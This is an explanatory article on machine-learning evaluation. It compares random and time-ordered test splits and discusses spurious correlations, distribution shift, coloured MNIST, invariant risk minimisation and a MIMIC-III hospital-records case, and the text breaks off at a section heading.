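# Random and time-ordered test splits: what each reveals about a model's reliance on spurious relations

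## Random splits, time-ordered splits and spurious relations

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples. It takes a description of a case (a photograph, a patient's record, the text of a post), called the input, and predicts some fact about the case, called the label. The individual parts of the input are called features. To estimate how often a model will be wrong on new cases, people usually hold back some labelled examples during fitting and then score the model's predictions on them.

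There are two common ways to choose test examples. For a random split, the developer shuffles the dataset and sets aside a share of it, regardless of when each example was collected. For a time-ordered split, the developer picks a cut-off date, trains on everything earlier and tests on everything later. In *SEROA* (2026), a paper on recognising which online service a stream of encrypted network traffic belongs to, three published models each had a macro-F1 score above 90% under a random split and roughly 75% under a time-ordered one. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each service, then averages over the services. The score gap is the random-split score minus the time-ordered score for the same kind of model. A large gap may mean that the model learned something peculiar to its training period, but it may also have several other causes, and most of the effort goes into distinguishing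 between them.

### Training, validation and test sets

A model can be perfect on the data it was trained on and still be useless, so it must be tested on examples held back from training. Seldin (2026), in the university textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training example. For a case already in the training set, the most similar example is the case itself, so the rule's training error is zero even though its error on new cases usually isn't. Researchers therefore divide data into a training set for fitting the model and a held-out set for scoring it.

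A developer who has to choose between models needs a further part of the data, called a validation set. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, could take a vote among one, five or fifty neighbours. The developer scores each version on the validation set and keeps the best. But the winner probably won partly by luck on those examples, so its validation score makes it look better than it is. The final score should therefore come from a test set that played no part in the choice. Seldin points out that a set called a test set can still end up being used for choosing. Someone who dislikes the test score, tries a neural network instead, and keeps it because it does better on the same test set has used that set to choose a model and now needs fresh data.

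*Cross-validation*, a page in the user guide for the popular Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates a random split on measurements of 150 iris flowers. The example shuffles the data, trains a simple classifier on 90 flowers and tests it on the other 60, where it gets 96% right. A single split of this kind leaves much of the data unused for training, and the result depends somewhat on the shuffle. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer instead divides the data into k parts, or folds (usually five or ten), trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been used for testing. On the irises, five folds give 96%, 100%, 96%, 96% and 100%, for an average of 98%.

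A developer can repeat a time-ordered split too, by moving the cut-off date forward. With six observations in time order, the library's routine trains on the first three and tests on the fourth, then trains on the first four and tests on the fifth, then trains on the first five and tests on the sixth. K-fold cross-validation without shuffling differs because when it tests on the earliest fold, the model has trained on everything that came afterwards.

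### What each score estimates

Nearly all the theory behind these procedures assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). As scikit-learn explains it, this means that all the examples come from the same process and that earlier examples don't affect later ones. Drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back would satisfy both conditions. Either condition can fail without the other, and Seldin describes the consequences. If the examples depend on one another, the measured error may converge to the true error more slowly than the theory predicts, or never. If new data come from a different distribution, the measured error may be accurate for the original distribution but not for the new data, where the error matters.

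If the data were i.i.d., testing on the first part of the file, the last part or a random part would give the same score on average, provided the training sets were the same size. So a score gap too large to be explained by chance or training size is evidence that the data are not i.i.d.

With shuffled data, the training and test sets are both samples from one pool that mixes all the periods in the dataset. A random-split score therefore estimates the error on new draws from that pool of past data. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove a more exact result for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear formula. With this method, cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model at hand. The same holds for a single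 split. Whether the estimate is read as one model's error or as an average, it applies only to the population the data came from.

A time-ordered score estimates the error in one later period for a model trained only on earlier data. It does not average over possible futures, so it can depend on whether that period was quiet or turbulent. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of predicting clicks on advertisements, the gap was clear at one cut-off date and close to zero at another.

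### Why people shuffle

Shuffling is still useful, because the order of a file is often an accident unrelated to how anyone will use the model. Seldin's example is a file in alphabetical order. If such a file lists companies and is split at the letter S without shuffling, the model trains on few names beginning with "The" or "United" but is tested on many. A worse case is a file in which all the examples with the same label are grouped together. If the 150 irises were sorted by species, fifty of each, three unshuffled folds would test each model only on a species missing from its training data. The score would be zero regardless of how good the classifier was.

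Shuffling also gives the training and test sets roughly the same mix of easy cases, hard cases and sources. This is useful for comparing two learning methods on a fixed population, or for checking whether the features carry any information about the label. A random split also suits a model that will only be applied to cases from the same pool of past data, such as one that fills in missing labels in an existing archive.

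Shuffling causes problems when the order of the data is meaningful. Seldin would keep product reviews in time order to see how much the error varies over time. The scikit-learn documentation warns against shuffling news articles, because the model is then tested on articles published close in time to those it trained on, which inflates the score. A deeper objection is that shuffling discards information about which relations change from one source to another.

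### Stable and spurious relations

The standard example is a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. It does well on similar photographs but fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and call a correlation spurious when it is not expected to keep holding as it did before. A stable relation, such as the one between an animal's shape and its name, carries over from one period, place or method of data collection to the next.

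Telling a spurious relation from a stable one requires data from more than one environment. An environment is a batch of data collected under one set of conditions, such as a single year, hospital or country. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong in both, but the difference in its strength is a sign that it may be spurious.

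Arjovsky and colleagues also give a version that can be worked out by hand. Let X1 be a random number with variance v. Let Y, the label, be X1 plus noise that also has variance v, and let X2 be Y plus noise with variance 1. X1 is then a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect. The best linear prediction of Y from both features puts a weight of 1/(v+1) on X1 and v/(v+1) on X2. These weights change with the environment, from about 0.09 and 0.91 where v is 10 to about 0.05 and 0.95 where v is 20. The best linear prediction from X1 alone has a weight of 1 in every environment, but where v is 10 its average squared error is 10, compared with about 0.9 for the prediction from both.

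A random split of data from these environments would therefore favour the rule that relies on X2, which is the correct choice for the pooled past data. But if X2 were generated differently, say fixed at one million, the rule fitted at v = 10 would predict roughly 909,000 whatever the value of Y, while the rule that uses X1 alone would be unaffected.

"Spurious" has more than one meaning. Statisticians use it for a correlation that is not causal, but such a correlation can still be stable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other (the phase of the moon drives both), but the relation is lasting, and a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they surveyed, only 12 treated spuriousness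 as a matter of causation. The most common idea, in 126 of the papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalise beyond the training data.

Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify what they want a model to generalise to. This matters because no relation holds under every conceivable change of data. Grass is a good cue for "cow" if the model will only classify images from a camera on one dairy farm, but a bad one if it will classify tourists' beach photos. Whether a relation is spurious therefore depends on where and when someone intends to use the model. A time-ordered split specifies part of this by setting a test period, although that period has already passed.

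### Possible causes of a score gap

Six causes come up again and again, alone or together.

- Leakage through near-copies: a laboratory records the same tissue sample twice with slightly different readings, and shuffling puts one record in the training set and the other in the test set.
- Concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the input: psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, and the same symptoms now get a different diagnosis.
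- Covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur while the label depends on them as before: a model that learned cats and dogs from photographs has to label cartoons.
- Label shift, a change in how common each label is: influenza goes from 2% of a clinic's patients to 20%, with the same symptoms as ever.
- Older or fewer training data: an early cut-off date leaves the model half as many examples as a random split would.
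- Chance: the later test set happens to contain a few dozen unusually hard cases.

Leakage is information in training that would not be available when the model is used, and near-copies are only one form of it. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on software for detecting leakage in biomedical studies, also lists repeated measurements of one patient, which let a model recognise the patient instead of the disease, and features that contain later events, such as a laboratory result from after the moment of prediction. A time-ordered split guards against only some of this leakage. A patient with visits before and after the cut-off date still appears in both the training and test sets, and a column with a hidden record of the outcome leaks it under either split.

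According to the University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *distribution shift*, a change over time can be any of the three shifts, as can a change between places or groups. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives regional differences in what Americans call soft drinks as an example of concept shift. A random split hides such changes because the model has already trained on examples from the same months or regions as its test examples.

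Older training data harm a model only if one of these shifts has occurred, since old data from an unchanging process are as good as new. The amount of training data matters even without a shift. If accuracy is still climbing steeply as examples are added, a model trained on half the data will do worse in any period, so a fair comparison uses training sets of equal size for both splits.

Seldin sets out a standard bound on chance error, Hoeffding's inequality. With m independent test examples, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by at least ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For a difference of ten percentage points, the bound is 27% with 100 examples and about four in a billion with 1,000. The bound assumes independent examples, and a thousand posts about one news event may carry only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. The usual error bars for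 cross-validation are also too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

Only some of the six amount to reliance on a spurious relation. Chance and a shortage of data clearly don't. Label shift need not, since the model may recognise influenza well but underestimate how common it is. A near-copy in the test set is a fault in the test, whatever else the model has learned. Concept shift comes closest, but if a profession has redefined a diagnosis, the model had learned the definition then in force, which is hardly a spurious relation. Covariate shift can expose a spurious relation, as with the cow on the beach. The relation between the whole photograph and its label hasn't changed, since anyone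 would have called that picture a cow before, though such pictures were rare. But the classifier used background colour, and the relation between that feature and the label has changed, because a sandy background no longer indicates a camel.

A drop in performance can sometimes be divided between these causes. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) examine a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained in West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, compared with 61% in Maryland. They first compare its error in the two states on the kinds of people common in both. A difference points to a changed relation between features and employment. The rest of the drop comes from changed inputs. Either Maryland has more of the people on whom the model already did poorly in West Virginia, or it has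 people of kinds that were rare in the training data. To identify the kinds of people common in both states, they train a second classifier to predict which state a record came from, and give the most weight to the records it cannot place. The same method works for two periods instead of two states. It can also be applied to the model's internal features instead of the raw input, and that version would detect failures like the one on the cow on the beach.

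Most reports of a score gap come without any such breakdown. In the encrypted-traffic study, though, the researchers compared each feature in the training and test data within each service category, and took the result as confirmation that the traffic had drifted. That argues against a pure label shift, which would have left the features within each category unchanged. It doesn't separate concept shift from covariate shift or rule out near-copies in the shuffled data. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found concept shift to be the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of cases, but that work concerned distribution shifts in general, and leakage can also contribute to a score gap.

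The flight-delay data in *Aeolus* (2025) show why a gap between random and time-ordered results is hard to interpret. Random splitting raised the models' AUC (the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a punctual one) by 0.057 on average. For one simple neural network, AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.645 while accuracy barely moved, from 68.9% to 68.8%, so the presence of a gap depended on the measure. *Aeolus* attributes the inflation both to leakage of future information and to a shift in the data over time. Both explanations may well be true, but a shift in flight patterns is relevant to how the model will perform next year, whereas leakage only means that the test was too easy. Researchers who find a gap in hospital records, malware or language models therefore have to check it against all six causes before attributing it to a spurious relation.

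## Handwritten and coloured digits: what shuffling removes

MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, has been a standard benchmark in machine learning since the 1990s. Its makers took the images from an older collection with a much harder test, and deliberately made the test easier by mixing two groups of writers that the older collection had kept apart. Each group of writers is an environment, just as a year is, although the groups differ by writer rather than by date. Researchers have since coloured the same digits red and green to build the best-known artificial example of a spurious relation.

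### How the makers of MNIST mixed the writers

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted software that could read handwritten census forms, and it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help build a dataset for comparing candidate programs. Wagstaff (2026) describes what followed in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*. NIST collected handwriting from thousands of Census field staff and from 500 high-school students in Maryland, whose digits were meant as a difficult test from a new population. In an early comparison of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations, the students' digits were significantly harder to classify than the staff's. Handwriting may not have been the only reason, because NIST had also used different methods to cut single digits out of the two groups' forms.

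Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, who made MNIST, wanted training and test sets that resembled each other. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reproduces the recipe from a 1994 paper. The makers sorted digits from 500 students by writer and put 250 students' digits in each set, which gave each set nearly 30,000 student digits. They then brought each set to 60,000 with digits from Census staff. Later they cut the test set to 10,000 images, half from students and half from Census staff.

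No writer appears in both MNIST's training set and its test set. Each writer filled in a form with thirteen copies of each digit, so if the makers had shuffled individual images, a classifier could have trained on twelve of someone's sevens and been tested on the thirteenth. Near-copies of test images would then have leaked into the training set. MNIST's test set should therefore give a fair estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new writers drawn from the same half-and-half mixture of populations.

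Yadav and Bottou checked this by recovering the 50,000 test images that MNIST's makers had cut and never distributed, and which had since disappeared. They rebuilt the image processing by trial and error, matched each rebuilt training digit to its MNIST original, and used the worst matches to find their mistakes. All but about 0.25% of the rebuilt training images eventually lined up with the originals to the pixel. They then tested well-known classifiers on the recovered test digits. LeNet-5, an early neural network for images, misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The error rates were 2.95% and 3.19% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and 0.24% and 0.32% for the most accurate model they tried.

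Every classifier had a slightly higher error rate on the recovered digits, as expected if 25 years of choosing models by their scores on the same 10,000 images had made those scores slightly too good. But the ordering of the classifiers hardly changed, and the best model on the official digits was also the best on the recovered ones. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to testing every classifier on the same digits. If one classifier misreads four digits out of 10,000 that another reads correctly, and the reverse never happens, the first can be called worse with 95% confidence. Separating two ordinary error bars would take a difference about ten times as large.

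The mixed test ranked methods well for a fixed population of writers, but it can't estimate how well a model trained on Census clerks' digits would read those of teenage students, which was the purpose of NIST's harder test. The official score also hides the contrast between the groups. The Census half of the test set comes from only 48 people, whose neat digits add little to the total error, so most of the mistakes are on the students' half. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shifting population is far more dangerous than overuse of a well-matched test set. Their reconstruction also restored the record of who wrote each digit, which was missing from MNIST as distributed. Wagstaff considers it still an open question which writers or collection methods produced the harder digits.

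### The argument against shuffling

Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST as an example of what shuffling removes. Mixing the writers made the training and test sets more alike, but it discarded the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to another. Bottou makes this point in *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, a lecture on the same work: "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" People collect data at different times and places, with different biases, then shuffle the records and treat them as i.i.d.

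It is easy to state exactly what goes missing. From a shuffled file, a researcher can still work out that some feature agrees with the label 85% of the time. She can no longer work out whether it agreed 85% of the time in every batch, or 90% in one and 80% in another. (Strictly, the harm comes from dropping the record of where each example came from. If the file still has a column for the date or the writer, anyone can sort it again.)

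Bottou's lecture also raises a puzzle. We expect a spurious relation to fail in the future, often because it sometimes failed in the past, yet it appears in the data we already have. Both can be true because the relation holds in the pooled data, but its strength varies from batch to batch. We can see that variation only if we keep the batches separate.

Bottou's example is a 2014 system that recognised actions in photographs and was right about 70% of the time. Given a picture of a person near a telephone but not using it, the system reported a phone call. This was a reasonable guess, because people shown near a phone in a typical photo collection usually are making a call, the sort of moment people photograph. Bottou calls the algorithm statistically correct but says it misses the point. A random split of the same photographs would not have exposed the problem, because the test photographs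 would have had the same bias.

In frames from films, being near a phone is still a clue to a call, but a weaker one than in photographs. Film-makers favour phone calls too, but a film also contains the seconds before the person picks up and after they hang up, when the phone is close by and no call is in progress. This difference in strength is visible only if the photographs and film frames are kept apart, because pooling them gives a single strength somewhere in between.

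Weighting pooled batches cannot prepare a model for every later shift, as Bottou illustrates with search queries. Suppose, for illustration, that queries about going back to school make up 30% of traffic in one week and 20% in a later one. Any blend of the two weeks has a share between 20% and 30%. If the share then falls to 10%, no blend of the past weeks will match it, and a model tuned to the worst blend has no guarantee there. The new week equals twice the later week minus the earlier one, which is a mixture with a negative weight. If no small adjustment to a rule could improve it in either past week taken separately, its error is flat in both weeks and therefore in any weighted sum of them, even with negative weights. Flat error is not always the lowest error, but the model tuned to the worst blend does not guarantee even flat error in the new week.

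This helps only if the batches differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random subsets of one dataset don't count as two environments, since both follow the same distribution. They also warn against dividing the data by whatever variable happens to be available. For instance, if someone sorted digits by whether the shape matched the recorded label, shape would predict the label perfectly in one batch and be wrong every time in the other, so a stable relation would look unstable. Dates are usually safer because they aren't derived from the label.

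### A worked example with three years of digits

An invented example, based on the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, illustrates what the two kinds of split can reveal. A file contains equal numbers of digits from each of three years, and the task is to predict whether a digit is five or more. In every year, 25% of the recorded labels are wrong, so a perfect reading of the shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in year 1, 80% in year 2 and 10% in year 3. The errors in shape and colour are independent.

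A model can use shape or colour. Using both doesn't help here, because when they conflict the best guess relies on the more reliable one, which gives the same predictions as using that one alone.

| Data and split | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2, shuffled | 85% | 75% |
| Train on year 1, test on year 2 | 80% | 75% |
| The same, with the two years swapped | 90% | 75% |
| Colour at 90% in both years, either split | 90% | 75% |
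| Train on years 1 and 2, test on year 3 | 10% | 75% |
| All three years, shuffled | 60% | 75% |

When years 1 and 2 are shuffled together, the colour rule scores ten points higher than the shape rule, and it is the better choice for that pool.

Training on year 1 and testing on year 2 is a proper time-ordered test, yet colour still scores higher than shape. A developer who picks the model with the higher score on later data will therefore pick colour. The only warning is that colour's accuracy falls from 90% on held-back digits from year 1 to 80% in year 2, while shape's accuracy stays the same. With a thousand test digits, the standard error is a little over one percentage point, so a ten-point fall is easy to see if the developer compares the two scores. Interpreting the fall also requires the comparison with shape, because sloppier labelling in year 2 would have lowered the accuracy of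 both rules.

With the two years swapped, the colour rule scores 90% on the later data and 85% under a random split. The score gap is now minus five points, so the model appears to improve over time, although it uses the same rule with the same weakness. A small or negative gap is therefore not proof that a model relies on stable relations.

If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both years, the random and time-ordered scores are both 90%. No other way of dividing those two years would help, because the data contain no evidence that colour is less reliable than shape. Someone could suspect this only from outside knowledge, such as how the digits were coloured.

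Under a time-ordered split with the cut-off date at the end of year 2, testing on year 3 exposes the spurious relation between colour and digit. A time-ordered test exposes a spurious relation this clearly only when the relation stops holding during the test period, which the developer cannot control.

The last row of the table supports shuffling. Colour agrees with the label only 60% of the time across all three years, so a model fitted to the shuffled pool does better by following shape. But this works only if the model can't distinguish the years. Suppose the scanner changed each year and left a faint tint in the background. A flexible model could then follow colour in years 1 and 2 and do the opposite in year 3, scoring 90%, 80% and 90%. Its average of 86.7% on the random split would be well above the 75% for shape. For year 4, the model has two contradictory rules and no sound basis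 for choosing between them. If the tint in year 4 resembled that of year 3 but colour again agreed with the label 90% of the time, the model would be right on only 10% of digits. Models do infer the date from real data in a similar way, for example from rumours posted on social media.

### The published experiment and invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues ran their experiment with real MNIST images. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They trained a small neural network by empirical risk minimisation, the standard method, which minimises the average loss over the pooled training examples. The network was right on 87.4% of the training images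 and 17.1% of the test images, far worse than guessing.

The training figure is slightly above the 85% that colour alone allows, presumably because the network had memorised some of the flipped labels. Colour was clearly the problem, because a network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% that shape alone allows.

The design depends on the flipped labels. Without them, shape would predict the label perfectly, colour would be the weaker clue under any split, and using it would do little to improve predictions in ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point, remarking that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding when people produce labels by looking at the image and mostly agree. The coloured digits prove that a network can fail badly by relying on a stronger but unstable clue, but they do not show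 how often that happens with ordinary photographs.

The remedy they propose is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The idea is to find features of the input for which the best classifier is the same in every environment. That condition is hard to impose directly, so they replace it with a more practical formula, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the model, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. The slope measures whether scaling the output up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that environment. If the slope is zero, the output is already scaled correctly. λ sets how heavily the formula penalises nonzero slopes, and when λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

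Years 1 and 2 of the worked example show why this can work. Suppose the two labels are +1 and −1, the loss is half the squared difference between output and label, and a model outputs +0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other. In year 1, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the best output would be 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1). In year 2 it would be 0.6. The model's output is therefore too small in year 1 and too large in year 2, giving slopes of −0.07 and +0.07. These cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training leaves the output unchanged. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding, so they don't cancel. A model that outputs ±0.5 according to shape has a slope of zero in both years. Its ordinary loss summed over the two years is higher, 0.75 against 0.51, but its total, including the penalty, is lower once λ is above about 25.

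By the same calculation, if someone shuffled the two years together and treated the two random halves as environments, colour would agree with the label 85% of the time in both. A colour model could then have a slope of zero in each half, apart from chance variation, and would avoid the penalty.

On the coloured MNIST images, the network trained with IRMv1 scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. Its test score was slightly lower than the grey-image network's and fifty points higher than that of a network trained the ordinary way.

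### What the critics found

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour, so that they could calculate the answer exactly without training a network. With the original percentages, IRMv1 finds the shape rule. They then raised shape's agreement with the label to 90%, with colour at 80% and 75% in the two training environments. Although shape is now the better clue in both training environments, the solution to IRMv1 with a very large λ relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. When colour's agreement drops to 10%, the IRMv1 solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone.

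The formula measures only whether the output as a whole is too strong or too weak. In the two training environments, the faulty solution is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they conflict. These errors balance, so no overall adjustment helps and the slope is zero. Adding more training environments makes no difference as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. All of these solutions still predict the label that shape indicates, so the fault here affects the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

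*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) acknowledges the failure, restates when it occurs and proposes a different way to balance accuracy against invariance. At the original setting, where shape disagrees with a quarter of the labels, IRMv1 recovers the invariant rule. With squared loss, the failure can occur when shape disagrees with fewer than about 15% of the labels, even with infinitely many environments. This matters because one would hope for labels at least that clean in most practical tasks. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) reports that small changes in the best-fitting solution can also make IRMv1 unstable enough to generalise less well than ordinary training.

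IRM may also fail because there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data in which some features keep the same relation to the label in every environment and others, the environmental features, do not. In the linear case, they prove that IRM recovers the stable rule if there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the solution depends on environmental features, and a rule that uses *only* those features can have a lower training loss than the best stable rule. A photograph may have hundreds of incidental features, and very few datasets cover hundreds of periods. For non-linear models, they show that a predictor can come very close to satisfying the IRM formula and be nearly identical to the stable rule on the training data, yet score almost zero where the environmental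 features' relation to the label has reversed.

These proofs show that bad solutions exist, but not whether training would find one in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their requirement on the number of environments pessimistic, noting that two were often enough in their experiments. They also said they had no guarantee for the non-linear case.

The practical difficulty is choosing settings such as λ, and the result depends on which environments are used to choose them. Kamath and colleagues report that the original experiment tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When they reran both methods with random settings, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss. But the IRMv1 network that performed best on the training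 environments did worse in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, examined the problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compares many methods on a common suite of tests called DomainBed. *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the DomainBed procedure. One option is to hold back a random 20% of each training environment as a validation set. This random split favours colour for the same reason as in the worked example. With settings chosen this way, IRM scored 10.1% in the reversed environment and ordinary training scored 10.0%. Another option, closer to a time-ordered test, is to hold out a whole training environment at a time. IRM then scored 10.0%, because a model trained where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and validated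 where it agrees 80% of the time still does best by following colour. IRM reached 65.2%, against 30.0% for ordinary training, only when the validation data came from the reversed environment.

In defence of IRM, *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that DomainBed trains on batches of fewer than 512 images, while the original experiment used batches of 25,000, and that small batches make it much harder to detect a difference between environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a somewhat better result for IRM with whole environments held out, 23.1% against 10.0% for ordinary training, but with a spread of 10.7 points. IRM can therefore produce a network that follows shape, but in most of these experiments researchers needed examples from the reversed environment to identify such a network. A developer worried about next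 year's data would not have those examples.

The benefit shrinks further on natural data. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tried the method on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*. In a toy version with single letters, an extra letter agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the true relation agreed 75% of the time. Ordinary training scored 85% in training and 0% in testing, where the extra letter was always wrong. IRM scored 75% in training and 100% in testing, because the test labels contained no errors.

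The next experiment used real sentences and a large pretrained language model, with an added artificial marker that agreed with the label 70% and 90% of the time. When the marker was always wrong, ordinary training scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%. A model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM's gain was small partly because the sentences themselves predicted the label better than the marker did, so ordinary training had never relied on the marker alone. With biases that occur naturally in such datasets, IRM's advantage was again small and varied a lot with the random starting point. It tended to help when the bias was strong and common and the training set was large.

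### What the training data must contain

In the worked example, no split could help when colour was at 90% in both years. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) has a general theorem to the same effect. It defines γ as a measure of how differently the environments disturb the spurious relation. If γ is zero, the stable features may be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If γ is above zero and the disturbances are varied enough, the stable features can be identified, and in one well-structured setting the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ². In that setting, halving the difference between two years would quadruple the number of examples needed.

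The same work proves, under a computational hardness assumption, that in some worst cases no efficient algorithm can separate the stable features from the spurious ones, even when the data are sufficient to do so. It recommends measuring how much the environments differ before blaming the method for a failure.

A relation that holds across varied environments may not hold later. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which conditions change continuously and a model has access to infinitely many environments from the first quarter of the change, yet a relation that is stable throughout that quarter can break afterwards. They can rule this out only by assuming that the change follows a particularly regular kind of mathematical function, which is a strong assumption for data from hospitals or the news.

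Some recent methods use time to find unlabelled environments. In a simulation from *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), a spurious feature agrees with the label at one rate in the first half of the period and at another in the second, and several methods infer the environments from the time of each example. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) presents the coloured digits as one ordered sequence. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first half, 60% in the second half and 10% in the test. The method looks for features in which a distribution-shift detector can find no change, and the resulting network treats the same digit in red and in green as almost identical.

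If someone shuffled that sequence first, colour would agree with the label 75% of the time throughout. Shape agrees just as often, because a quarter of the labels are flipped here too, so only the order of the examples distinguishes the two features.

*GRIT* (2025) adds 256 pairs of images to the coloured digits. Each pair shows the same digit in both colours, so a model can learn from the data that colour can change while the label stays the same. *GRIT* assigns the digits to training and validation sets before colouring them. Each validation digit appears in three coloured versions, so shuffling after colouring could have put versions of the same digit in both sets.

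All of this assumes that a model should ignore colour. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version of the coloured digits in which colour does affect the label, by an amount that varies between environments. A model that discards colour because its relation to the label is unstable then loses useful information. The paper instead proposes modelling the environment explicitly, so that a predictor can use colour where it affects the label without depending on it where the relation is only a coincidence.

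## Hospital records: a change of software exposes what the model had learned

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed the software that its intensive care units used to record patients' measurements. The old system, CareVue, filed heart rate under the code 211, and the new one, MetaVision, filed it under 220045. A model trained on the old codes now received blanks instead of readings, even though patients' hearts were no different. The hospital broke the relation by accident, whereas researchers working with the coloured digits chose when colour would stop matching the label. Researchers who knew the year of each admission could measure how much the change harmed the model's predictions.

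### Why the public records hide the year

The hospital's intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 make up MIMIC-III, a database that any researcher can use after taking a course and signing an agreement. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) explain that US privacy rules required them to remove eighteen kinds of identifying detail, including dates. They shifted each patient's dates into the future by a single random amount, so that every stay falls between 2100 and 2200. The shift preserves the time of day, the day of the week, the approximate season and the interval between any two events in one patient's record. But it destroys the order of the patients, so someone treated in 2003 may appear decades after someone treated in 2011.

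Anyone who used the public data therefore had to split it without regard to the year of care, so a model could train on patients from 2011 and be tested on patients from 2003. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained restricted access to the true year of care through a Limited Data Use Agreement. They also point out that the codes show which of the two systems recorded a stay, so anyone could have sorted the public data into before and after 2008. An earlier group had sorted it this way, but treated the two systems as a stand-in for two hospitals.

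### The design of the experiment

The researchers used each patient's first stay in intensive care if the patient was over 15 and stayed at least 36 hours, which left 21,877 stays. A model used the first 24 hours of data to predict either death in intensive care, which occurred in 7.4% of stays, or a stay of more than three days, which occurred in 47.1%. The 36-hour minimum left at least twelve hours between the prediction and the event.

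The raw data had 181 codes for laboratory results and vital signs. For each code and hour, the model received the latest reading, an indicator of whether staff had taken a reading that hour, and the time since the last one. More than 90% of the hourly readings were missing because staff order tests according to medical need.

Nestor and colleagues prepared these data in four ways. The first kept the raw codes. The second used expert knowledge to sort the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, converting units and averaging the readings, so that 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate". The third compressed the raw data into 68 numbers per hour by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. The fourth grouped codes automatically by matching their written descriptions against a medical dictionary.

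They trained four kinds of model on each version, except the compressed one, where they left out one neural network. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and a random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. The other two, LSTM and GRU-D, are neural networks that process the hours in sequence. GRU-D also has a built-in way of handling missing readings.

For the random split, they shuffled all the years together. For the time-ordered splits, they tested on each year from 2003 onwards and varied the training data: only 2001 and 2002, only the year before the test year, or all years before the test year. The last setup imitates a hospital that retrains its model every year on all its past data.

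### What happened in 2008

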